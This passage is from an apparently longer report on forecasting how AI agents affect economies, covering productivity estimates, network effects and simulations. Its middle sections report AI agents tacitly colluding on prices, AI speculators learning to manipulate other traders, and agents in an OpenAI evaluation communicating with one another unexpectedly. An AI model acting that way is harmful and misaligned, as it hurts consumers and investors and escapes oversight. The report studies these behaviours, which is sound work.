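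Comparing towns where agents arrived at different times could reveal effects that a new study would take years to observe. But the towns that adopt first are unlikely to be typical. In the German data, the stations that adopted pricing software were in denser areas and already faced more competition.

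## Forecasting totals when individual effects are uncertain

A forecaster may be able to predict a town's total retail sales without knowing which shops will lose customers because of agents. If an agent sends a shopper to one of the town's bakeries instead of another, the forecast may be wrong for both bakeries, but the errors cancel in the total.

Unrelated errors tend to average out. Suppose a region has 100 trades of equal size, and the forecast for each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the forecast for the whole region is typically wrong by only one point. But the errors may share a cause, such as a wrong assumption about an agent that all 100 trades use. If the correlation between any two errors is then 0.25, the typical error for the region is about five points, and dividing the region into more trades barely reduces it.

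### Judging stability from rough estimates

Some properties of a whole system depend little on the exact strength of each link. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (Barabás and Allesina, 2017) replaced the entries of interaction matrices with rough labels that an experienced ecologist could assign without measuring anything. One of its best versions had seven labels: strong, medium and weak in each direction, and no effect. "Medium" meant a quarter of the strongest effect and "weak" a sixteenth.

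They tried this on thousands of random matrices for 50 to 500 species, and deliberately put 10% of the links in the wrong category. The rough matrix gave the right answer about stability for 90% of the systems very close to the border between stable and unstable, which are the easiest to get wrong. Accuracy rose to 97% when they included systems somewhat further from the border. With only three labels, however, the answer was wrong more often than right.

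Stability depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix. In a large matrix without strong patterns, these depend mainly on the average and spread of the entries, so labels that are too high largely offset those that are too low. In Barabás and Allesina's simplest example, the estimated leading eigenvalue was 22% too high with three labels and 6% too high with five.

The net effect on a single species is much more sensitive, because inverting the matrix means dividing by its eigenvalues. Suppose we estimate that one pattern of change fades at 1% a year, but the true rate could be two percentage points higher or lower. If the true rate is 3%, a lasting push of one unit a year eventually moves the system by 33 units. If it is 0.1%, the same push moves the system by 1,000 units, and if it is below zero, the system never settles. Barabás and Allesina suspect that natural communities have eigenvalues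 close to zero, because they contain many rare species that a small change could wipe out. An economy with many firms on the verge of closing may have the same problem.

The rough method can misjudge even stability. In nine real food webs, it always made the system look less stable than the detailed matrix did. It can also fail when a few very strong links dominate, because it then treats nearly every other link as zero.

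Barabás and Allesina found that measuring a few links very accurately helped little, because stability depends on many links together. Such measurements had helped Iles and Novak a lot because a single strong link can decide the direction of a net effect. Before paying for precise measurements, a forecaster could therefore ask people who know each trade to label its links, and use the labels to check whether the economy would settle at all.

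### Hulten's theorem

An economy that settles could still end up richer or poorer. For total output, economists have a rule that requires even less knowledge of the network, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. It applies to an efficient economy, in which competition keeps prices at cost and nothing, such as a monopoly or a tax, keeps workers and materials from their most valuable use. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give the rule as

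change in total output ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × industry's productivity gain.

If agents raise productivity by 20% in an industry whose sales are worth 5% of GDP, total output rises by about 5% × 20% = 1%. This holds no matter who the industry buys from or sells to.

Suppose bakers learn to make 1% more bread with the same flour, ovens and staff. If nobody changes anything else, the economy gains bread worth 1% of bakery sales. Some bakers may then move to other jobs. But in an efficient economy, an extra hour of a worker's time is worth the same in every industry, because workers would otherwise have moved already. Moving a few of them therefore adds almost nothing to the total. The network affects who does what, but its effect on total output is negligible when the gain is small.

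Sales include goods sold to other firms, so industries' sales can add up to more than 100% of GDP. If farmers sell €40 of wheat to bakers, who sell €100 of bread to households, GDP is €100 but sales are €140. A 1% productivity gain in both trades raises GDP by 1.4%, because farmers grow 1% more wheat and bakers make more bread from each sack.

We needed every entry in the matrix to forecast how agents would affect freelancers, but we can forecast total output from just the size of the direct gain and the industry's sales share, which statistical offices publish.

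### Acemoglu's forecast and later estimates

The size of the direct gain can be very hard to estimate, as forecasts of AI's effect on productivity show. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one such forecast using a version of Hulten's theorem for tasks instead of industries. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

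Acemoglu expected AI to affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table that compares such forecasts. He expected this to raise productivity by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which implies an average saving of about 15% on the affected tasks.

The result depends entirely on those inputs, which date from before the release of agents such as Muse and Dots. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the same multiplication would give 6% over the decade, almost nine times as much. Hulten's theorem removes the uncertainty about the network, but an error in the direct effect still produces a proportional error in the total.

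*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, which used the same framework but took its inputs from records of how people use its model Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.1 points a year to total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used), about 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Its estimate for labour productivity (output per hour worked) was 1.8 points. Economists at the bank BMO report that Anthropic lowered its labour productivity estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. They point out that the company has an interest in optimistic estimates, and they put most private-sector estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 points.

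Academic estimates of AI's effect on productivity also vary widely. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists estimates from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to about 0.6. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters.

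### What the 2026 data can settle

US labour productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

These figures do not show how much of the growth came from AI. An Economist article that The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives other reasons why productivity had been rising. Tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, and temporary employment had fallen sharply. Both changes raise average productivity even if no individual worker becomes more productive.

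Surveys of firms found that AI had small effects up to 2025 but that firms expected larger ones afterwards. In a talk at Princeton (2026), the economist Nick Bloom reported that 91% of executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, but only 39% expected none over the next three. Executives may overestimate the gains. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, finance chiefs put the average gain in labour productivity from AI at 1.8% for 2025, but their revenue figures implied only 0.6%. For 2026, the figures were 3.0% and 1.8%.

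By March 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, reported signs of AI's effect in revised national figures. A lasting gain of one percentage point a year should become visible over several years, but a gain of 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The latest figures therefore can't show whether Acemoglu was right, although they are consistent with a much larger effect.

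The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on the total itself, US labour productivity growth. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The bet has a clear outcome and end date, but no baseline without AI, so a win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth.

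### Large changes and inputs that are hard to replace

Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, a small loss of productivity in either would reduce GDP by about the same amount. But Baqaee and Farhi point out that a large loss would be much worse in electricity, because shoppers can go to another store, while factories can't run without power.

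The theorem uses the sales share from before the change, but a large change alters that share. When something essential becomes scarce, its price rises so much that people spend more on it in total, and each further loss reduces total output by more than the last. When it becomes plentiful, its share shrinks and each further gain adds less to output.

The oil crises of the 1970s show how much this can matter. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that crude oil production fell 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Oil made up 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so the theorem gives a loss of 1.8% × 13% = 0.23% of world output. By 1979, oil's share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares gives a loss of 0.61%, about 2.6 times as much. The size of the fall in production is debatable, but it does not affect this ratio. A forecaster cannot make the same correction in advance because the later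 share is unknown until the shock has happened.

The next table shows how much total output rises when agents raise productivity in an industry with 5% of sales. It applies Baqaee and Farhi's formulas to an invented economy in which workers can move freely and labour is the only input. If the industry's product and other products are poor substitutes for each other, a 1% fall in its relative price raises the relative quantity people buy by 0.5%. If they are good substitutes, the quantity rises by 2%.

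| Productivity in the industry | Hulten's theorem | Hard to replace | Easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Doubled | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Ten times higher | 12% | 7% | 45% |

(The first figure is 0.9% instead of 1% because the exact formula uses logarithms.) The theorem is accurate enough in both cases for a 20% gain, but for a tenfold gain its estimate is far too high in one case and far too low in the other. Even if the hard-to-replace product became free, output would rise by less than 11%, because people would still have to produce everything else.

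Agents could make a few kinds of work many times cheaper, so large changes are a concern. A building firm whose agents draw up plans in minutes still needs bricklayers and a permit. If most work is like this, a forecast based on today's shares will overstate what agents add. US productivity growth has been held back in a similar way. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it was 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have been 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales. It was lower because the industries that improved fastest shrank as a share of the economy.

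The error can be in the opposite direction when only one firm gets better agents. Rival firms' products are usually easy to substitute for one another, so that firm can take customers from its rivals and apply its gain to far more sales.

Losing agents could be more like losing electricity. Firms might spend very little on agents, as the world did on oil in 1972, but an outage would be costly if they had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

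### Markets that are not efficient

Hulten's theorem can also fail for small changes if firms charge more than their costs. Suppose a worker costs €100 a day everywhere. An extra day of work adds goods worth €100 at a firm that sells at cost, and €120 at a firm that charges 20% above cost. If agents send customers from the first firm to the second and a worker follows, output rises by €20 a day, although nobody has become more productive. If the customers and the worker move the other way, output falls.

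Baqaee and Farhi's *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2017, revised 2020) extends the theory to such economies. They estimate that shifts of business towards firms with high markups account for about half of US productivity growth between 1997 and 2015, and that eliminating markups would raise productivity by about 15%. They warn against taking the exact numbers literally because they had to fill large gaps in the data, but effects anywhere near this size are too big to leave out of a forecast.

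This is the most serious of the three failures for a forecast about shopping or pricing agents, because it applies from the first day and to a release of any size. Shopping agents move customers between sellers, and pricing software can change markups, as it did at German petrol stations. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse would also make buyers pay more than sellers receive.

To correct for this, a forecaster has to know whether the firms that gain customers have higher or lower markups than the firms that lose them. That again requires predicting individual effects, but only on average. It may be enough to know that customers are moving from small shops to large ones, without knowing which shops.

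### Who loses, and how badly things can go wrong

A correct total can be compatible with very different outcomes for individual people. If every household starts with the same income, a 1% rise in the total could mean that each gains 1%, or that one in ten loses 20% and the others gain about 3.3%. Baqaee and Farhi's 2019 model cannot distinguish these cases because it treats all consumers as a single household.

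*Forecasts of AI growth extended* includes a 2024 scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI raises growth to 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Everyone who wants a job still has one, so the harm would not show up in output or employment figures. Acemoglu, whose growth forecast is far smaller, also predicted a widening gap between income from capital and income from work. A forecaster who predicts a total should therefore forecast wages separately, and at least estimate how many people will be worse off.

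An accurate forecast of the average can also leave out a small chance of a very bad year. Baqaee and Farhi simulated an economy of 88 US industries with random changes in productivity, in which large rises and large falls were equally likely. In their main version, workers could not move between industries. Over four-year periods, the difficulty of replacing inputs lowered average output by about 1.3%, and deep slumps were much more common than equally large booms. The largest slumps came from industries that others depend on, such as oil and gas, even when those industries were not the biggest.

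The simulation assumed that shocks to different industries were unrelated, but agents that act alike could cause many shocks at once. To estimate the risk of a slump, a forecaster would need to know which firms could keep working without their agents, and for how long.

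## Allowing for agents that learn, react and share a model

The calculations so far use direct effects measured before the release. Those effects can change once agents arrive, because people adapt to the agents and the agents adapt to people and to one another. Many agents may also run on the same model, so they can all change at once.

### When the release changes the matrix

In the freelancer example, suppose a forecaster estimated *a* (the effect of firms' growth on freelance work) at 0.5 from past years, when firms had no agents to give the work to. After a large release, a growing firm may use agents instead of freelancers, and *a* might fall to 0.2. The net effect on freelancers would then be −0.29% for each unit of agents instead of −0.11%, even though the forecaster was right about how much work the agents take directly.

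This is an interaction modification, like the hawk that changes how much seed the mice eat. Evolution can also change interaction strengths. In laboratory tanks, algae can evolve within weeks to resist digestion by the microscopic animals that eat them. The animals then harm the algae less, so an interaction strength measured in the first week may be wrong by the tenth. Agents can change even faster, because a company can replace the model behind them overnight.

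Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment can go back up.

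The usual remedy is to model what people want and what constrains them, then work out what they would do under the new policy. For example, a forecaster could ask why firms hire freelancers. *a* will fall as agents improve if firms just want cheap, competent work, but it may hardly change if they want a person who can answer for mistakes. Modelling the agents' own behaviour this way requires knowing their goals, and Hadfield and Koh warn that even developers cannot be sure of those.

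### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change behaviour too. Suppose the number of freelance translators in a region would fall by 6% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point of predicted decline persuades another 0.25% to leave. A published forecast of 6% then leads to a fall of 7.5%. The forecast that comes true is 8%, the solution of

*F* = 6 + 0.25*F*.

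The reaction can also make the decline smaller than forecast. Suppose the decline would be 6% without government support, and each percentage point of predicted decline prompts the government to spend enough on support to prevent half a point. A forecast of 6% then leads to a decline of only 3%, and the forecast that comes true is 4%.

In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can allow for people's reactions to it and still be right, as long as a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The forecaster still has to know how strongly people will react. A forecaster who only wants to test a model can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast sealed until the outcome is known.

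### Conventions in groups of language models

Groups of agents can develop preferences that their members did not have at the start. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using agents that ran on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent could see only its own last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

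Groups of agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. Some letters won much more often than others. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about equally often, but the groups favoured one of them.

The bias came from how the agents responded to their experiences, so testing only their first choices would have missed it. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, one model's agents chose M next 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then M, they chose Q only 45% of the time.

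Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. An interaction matrix cannot represent such a tipping point, because it treats every effect as linear.

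Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models, when asked, assumed they had a single partner. Agents following a memorised script should also have kept to the agreed letter instead of giving way to a minority. This answers the objection well for the bias and the tipping points, but it does not show that similar conventions would form in a market, where one choice can cost more than another. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

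Tipping points may still be predictable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments with people in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point.

### Predicting a crowd from one agent

Researchers can ask an AI agent the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which they cannot do with a person. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used such tests to predict how far a post would spread among 1,000 agents on a simulated social network. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model.

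Whether an agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared. If *f*(*m*) is the probability that it shares when *m* contacts have done so, the probability that it has shared by then is

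1 − (1 − *f*(1)) (1 − *f*(2)) … (1 − *f*(*m*)).

For example, chances of 10%, 20% and 30% add up to about 50%.

With this formula and a map of the network, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far most posts spread, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. The predictions became much worse when they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. On networks where a few agents had very many contacts, the predicted reach was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. Averaging usually overestimated how easily posts spread, but it underestimated this for one post on a sparse network, so applying the same correction to every prediction would not work.

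The full method worked because these agents remembered nothing and reacted only to things the researchers had measured. Memory adds many more cases to test. In the letter game, an agent choosing between two letters can have 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 different memories of its last five meetings, and one choosing among ten can have 10 billion. A forecaster would have to find out which memories are common and test only those.

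The method also requires a map of who can influence whom. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation unexpectedly communicated with one another, creating links that were not on any map.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes two experiments that showed this. Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs consistently charged more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with LLM agents. They also found that small, harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose.

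The result depends on which agents are competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had LLM agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The researchers showed the agents their own prices, sales and profits, but did not tell them how demand responded to prices. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
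|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A forecaster who had tested only markets with two and three sellers would have expected a fourth seller to raise prices further. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research of this kind covers only two sellers, so that research is a weak guide to markets with more.

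Even the way a seller connects the model to the market can determine whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most older learning programs eventually drove prices close to cost. LLM agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high when they competed with agents of the same kind. LLM agents that received a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds pushed prices towards cost.

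A seller might also switch to updating less often just to save money. A forecaster who measured the agents' effect before the switch could then predict high prices in a market that had become competitive. Sellers may also mix the two approaches. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

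### Speculators that exploit other traders

AI traders can learn to limit competition in similar ways. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated speculators that had private information about a stock and learned to trade by trial and error. The speculators made higher profits than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating with each other.

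In a presentation for the European Central Bank, Goldstein (2026) described two ways this happened. When prices contained little random noise, the agents held back because aggressive trading by one would trigger aggressive trading by the others. When prices contained a lot of noise, the agents gave up aggressive strategies too readily, a flaw in their learning that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market became less liquid and prices contained less information.

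Speculators that plan ahead can do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) adds positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The AI speculators learned to buy together and push up the price. This drew in the feedback investors, and the speculators then sold at the inflated price. They could also do the reverse, starting with a coordinated sale.

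When feedback trading was strong, the simulated agents found strategies that made such a scheme work, again without communicating, even though it should be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the group can do little to punish a speculator that did not cooperate.

Before such agents arrive, a forecaster might see feedback investors as a minor source of price swings. Agents that learn to exploit these investors' habit greatly increase its influence on prices. Real investors who kept losing money might change their habits or leave the market, which would reduce that influence again. The initial damage is therefore a poor guide to the lasting effect.

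### Whether people can anticipate the agents

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, argued at the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026 that people may be unable to predict AI agents that can predict them. In an ordinary market, one trader may know facts that another does not, but both can describe the situation in the same terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents break this shared understanding. They have learned from human writing how people think and respond, but their own decisions may depend on concepts that no person can translate. Brunnermeier calls this "asymmetric understanding".

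Prices would then become harder to interpret, because observers could no longer work out from a trade what the trader knew. Central banks would also be at a disadvantage if agents could foresee their decisions. Brunnermeier adds in his slides that more detailed economic models would not solve the problem. The remedy for the Lucas critique depends on knowing what each party wants, and he doubts that anyone can fully specify or check an agent's goals.

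Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative worst case and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its risks. The experiments so far support only part of the argument. In Dou's experiments, speculators learned to exploit other traders, but those traders followed a simple rule. Goldstein says early theoretical work on people and algorithms trading against each other suggests people may still have the advantage in many cases.

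Rajan pointed out at the same meeting, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, that people will have AI too, so the contest may be between people with AI on both sides. Rajan also asked whether human decisions are any easier to explain.

The argument is also weaker for forecasting than for explanation, because someone can predict an agent without understanding it. Baumann and Starnini predicted how a thousand agents would behave by testing how the model responded, without knowing how it reached its decisions. But their method requires access to the same model and the same instructions, and companies may keep both secret from competitors and regulators. A forecaster who can test only the public version of an agent could be at the disadvantage Brunnermeier describes, even if humans are capable of understanding everything about the agent.

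Researchers could test Brunnermeier's claim by asking people, with and without AI help, to predict how agents will respond to a set of market events, and asking the agents to predict how the people will respond. If the agents predicted more accurately than even the people with AI help, that would support the claim.

### How a shared model shrinks the crowd

Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may be agents acting alike, as many investors did in the crash of 1987. Those investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of automatically selling shares as prices fall.

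A crowd of similar agents behaves like a much smaller crowd of independent ones. If *N* agents make decisions with an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For a large crowd this is about 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.25, a million agents are equivalent to only four independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applied this to AI agents that manage people's investments. The correlation between two clients' agents is

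*ρ* = (1 − *h*) [*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*].

*H* measures how concentrated the market for AI models is. It is the sum of the squared market shares, which is the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. The term *c* is the part of the models' views that all providers share, which Kohli sets at 0.48 based on earlier research. The term *h* is the part of an agent's view that depends on the individual client, which Kohli sets at 0.4.

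These values give a correlation of 0.49 and about 2.0 effective decision-makers, however many clients there are. Dividing the market among a very large number of equal providers would raise the second figure only to 3.5, because the outputs of models from different companies also tend to agree.

The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on *h*, for which Kohli cites no measurement. An *h* of 0.2 would give 1.5 effective decision-makers, and an *h* of 0.8 would give about six. Models may also agree less than Kohli assumes. Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite a verse of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly. Two returned quite different verses and the third returned prose. This is a very small test, and chatbots that write differently might still sell the same shares.

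### Kohli's simulated market

In simulations, Kohli found that something other than having only two effective decision-makers caused crashes. Each simulated client had an agent that formed a view of 20 large American stocks, adjusted the client's portfolio, checked its risk and traded. The agents followed fixed rules instead of running on language models. Half of them reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved theirs after a 15% loss. The underlying returns came from real data for 1990 to 2022.

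Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the stock index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It rose roughly with the square root of the agents' market share, so quadrupling that share would about double the loss.

This pattern comes largely from an assumption in Kohli's model, a common rule of thumb that a trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size. In a version where the effect was proportional to size and every agent used the automatic selling rules, losses more than tripled when adoption rose from 5% to 20%. Someone extrapolating from a small release would need to know which rule holds.

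The number of AI providers made little difference to these losses. When agents share an opinion, they mostly move money from one stock to another, which barely affects the index. The index falls when many agents sell everything at once, which happened in the simulation because they applied similar risk rules to the same market movements. Losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

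Concentration did matter when one provider failed. The index fell by 1.05% when false information reached only the agents of a provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. Having more providers did not help when all of them received the false information. Similarly, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports financial failures in simulations with several families of language models.

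Kohli also tested whether a regulator could forecast the losses using an index that combines the size of the agents' total daily trades, the market's volatility, how strongly trades move prices and how much the agents react to price falls they have caused. Kohli generated 240 economies with different settings, calculated the index from the first half of each one's history and used it to forecast losses in the second half. Leaving the agents' reactions out of the index made no difference to accuracy.

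In the 80 economies set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in losses (hold-out *R*² of 0.56). The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none. Even with the best index, the average error was 0.39 percentage points, large compared with a typical loss of 0.87%. All 240 economies came from the same simulator, so the index would probably do worse in a real market.

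Ordinary statistics would give little warning. The index's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

Spreading trades over five days cut the losses by 24%, giving agents more varied risk rules cut them by 52%, and limiting the agents' total trading on heavy days cut them by 35%. Together, the three measures cut losses by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Dividing clients equally among ten providers had no effect.

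In the full simulation, varying the rules of agents that sell when volatility rises cut losses by 65%, while spreading out their trades cut them by only 19%. Kohli's simpler linear equations had wrongly indicated that spreading out trades would work better for these agents. It did work better for agents that sell after a loss.

The direction of the agents' effect also varied between crashes. When Kohli replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash became about 8.6 percentage points deeper, but the 2008 crash became about 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

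All these figures come from a model, and there is not yet enough data on real agents' trades to check them. The model also leaves out traders who might bet against the agents, and these traders could make the sell-offs milder or worse.

### Fewer things to model, but errors that do not cancel

Agents that act alike are in some ways easier to forecast than people. A forecaster can test one model thoroughly and apply the results to every copy that has the same instructions and sees the same information. Rajan notes that differences in how AI systems are designed and trained make them less coordinated but also less predictable.

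The disadvantage is that a mistake about one copy applies to all of them, so it does not average out. The predicted direction can still be right, however. In the freelancer example with *a* at 0.5, suppose the agents are twice as capable as expected, so they take twice as much work from freelancers and help firms twice as much. The net effect on freelancers doubles from −0.11 to −0.22 but remains a loss. If only the help to firms doubles, the net effect becomes +0.22, a gain. When forecasters redraw uncertain values at random, they should therefore include draws in which the agents' effects are all too high or too low together, as well as draws in which each is wrong separately.

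An update to a shared model can also change how millions of agents choose between shops overnight, whereas human shoppers change their habits gradually. The forecaster should therefore record each measured effect with the model version the agents used, their instructions and the information they could see. When one of these changes, the forecaster can repeat a few of the original tests to find out which entries of the matrix need measuring again.

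## Trying the release in a simulated economy

A forecaster can run a simulated economy both with and without the agents, which nobody can do with a real one. The forecaster can also keep the agents in the simulation long enough for the slowest link in the causal chain to take effect. But the results describe the simulated economy, so the forecaster also needs evidence that the real one works similarly.

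### How to run a press in a simulation

1. Run the economy without the change until its main figures stop drifting. Otherwise the effect of the change gets mixed up with the economy's adjustment to its starting values.
2. Choose the outcomes, the length of the runs and the rules for discarding a run before comparing any results.
3. Make one change, such as giving 10% of shoppers an agent, and keep it in place to the end.
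4. Repeat the runs with and without the change, using the same random seeds for both. A seed is a number that fixes a simulation's chance events, such as which customer arrives first.
5. Repeat the comparison with another language model, reworded instructions and longer runs.
6. Audit the accounts to catch errors that create or destroy money.

Matching the seeds makes the estimate more precise. Suppose average income in a simulated town typically varies by 10% from seed to seed. If each version is run nine times and the two versions use different seeds, the estimated effect has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. If they share seeds and the matched runs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 2.1 points. The gain may be smaller with language models, because a model can respond differently to the same input, which changes what happens next.

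### A simulated town in Nepal

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes the fullest experiment of this kind, a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. One hundred agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. In the main experiments, all the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model.

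The researchers accepted 91 of 98 runs. They had planned 30 seeds for each main condition but used only nine, and made the runs twice as long as planned. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

In one experiment, a press, tourists arrived at a constant average rate throughout each run, which was 0.5 an hour in the low condition and 6 an hour in the high one. The low condition had eight runs because the researchers excluded one that had too few tourists under a rule they had set in advance.

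| | Low arrivals | High arrivals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

The differences in wages and repricing are small enough to be due to chance. In a real tourist town, we would expect busy owners to hire more staff or raise their pay, and the workers to spend some of the extra money locally. In the simulation, the extra money stayed with the businesses.

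According to the paper, tourists spent about 88,000 rupees in the low condition and 1,134,000 in the high one. Subtracting these amounts from revenue leaves about 202,000 and 203,000 rupees. Businesses therefore earned almost the same from everyone else in both conditions, and nearly all of the increase in revenue was a direct effect.

Part of the explanation is that owners hardly ever changed a price. Agents did so about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but did not test whether this would help. Two weeks is also a short time for wages to respond, and the longer runs all had ordinary numbers of tourists. The experiment therefore cannot show whether wages would have risen eventually.

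In another experiment, the simulated government made a one-time payment of 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents after one day. When the run ended thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, and that difference could be due to chance. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, according to research that Regmi and colleagues cite, although studies of people often measure spending over months.

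The audit makes it unlikely that the results came from an accounting error, such as money being lost on its way to workers. The total amount of money matched the sum of the agents' balances in all 41,328 hourly records, and every agent's change in wealth matched its own transactions.

### Changing the run length, the model and the memory

Regmi and colleagues also measured the correlation between agents' wealth rankings at the start and end of a run. A correlation of 1 would mean that no agent had changed rank.

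| Simulated weeks | Runs | Correlation | Agents that moved to a different wealth fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

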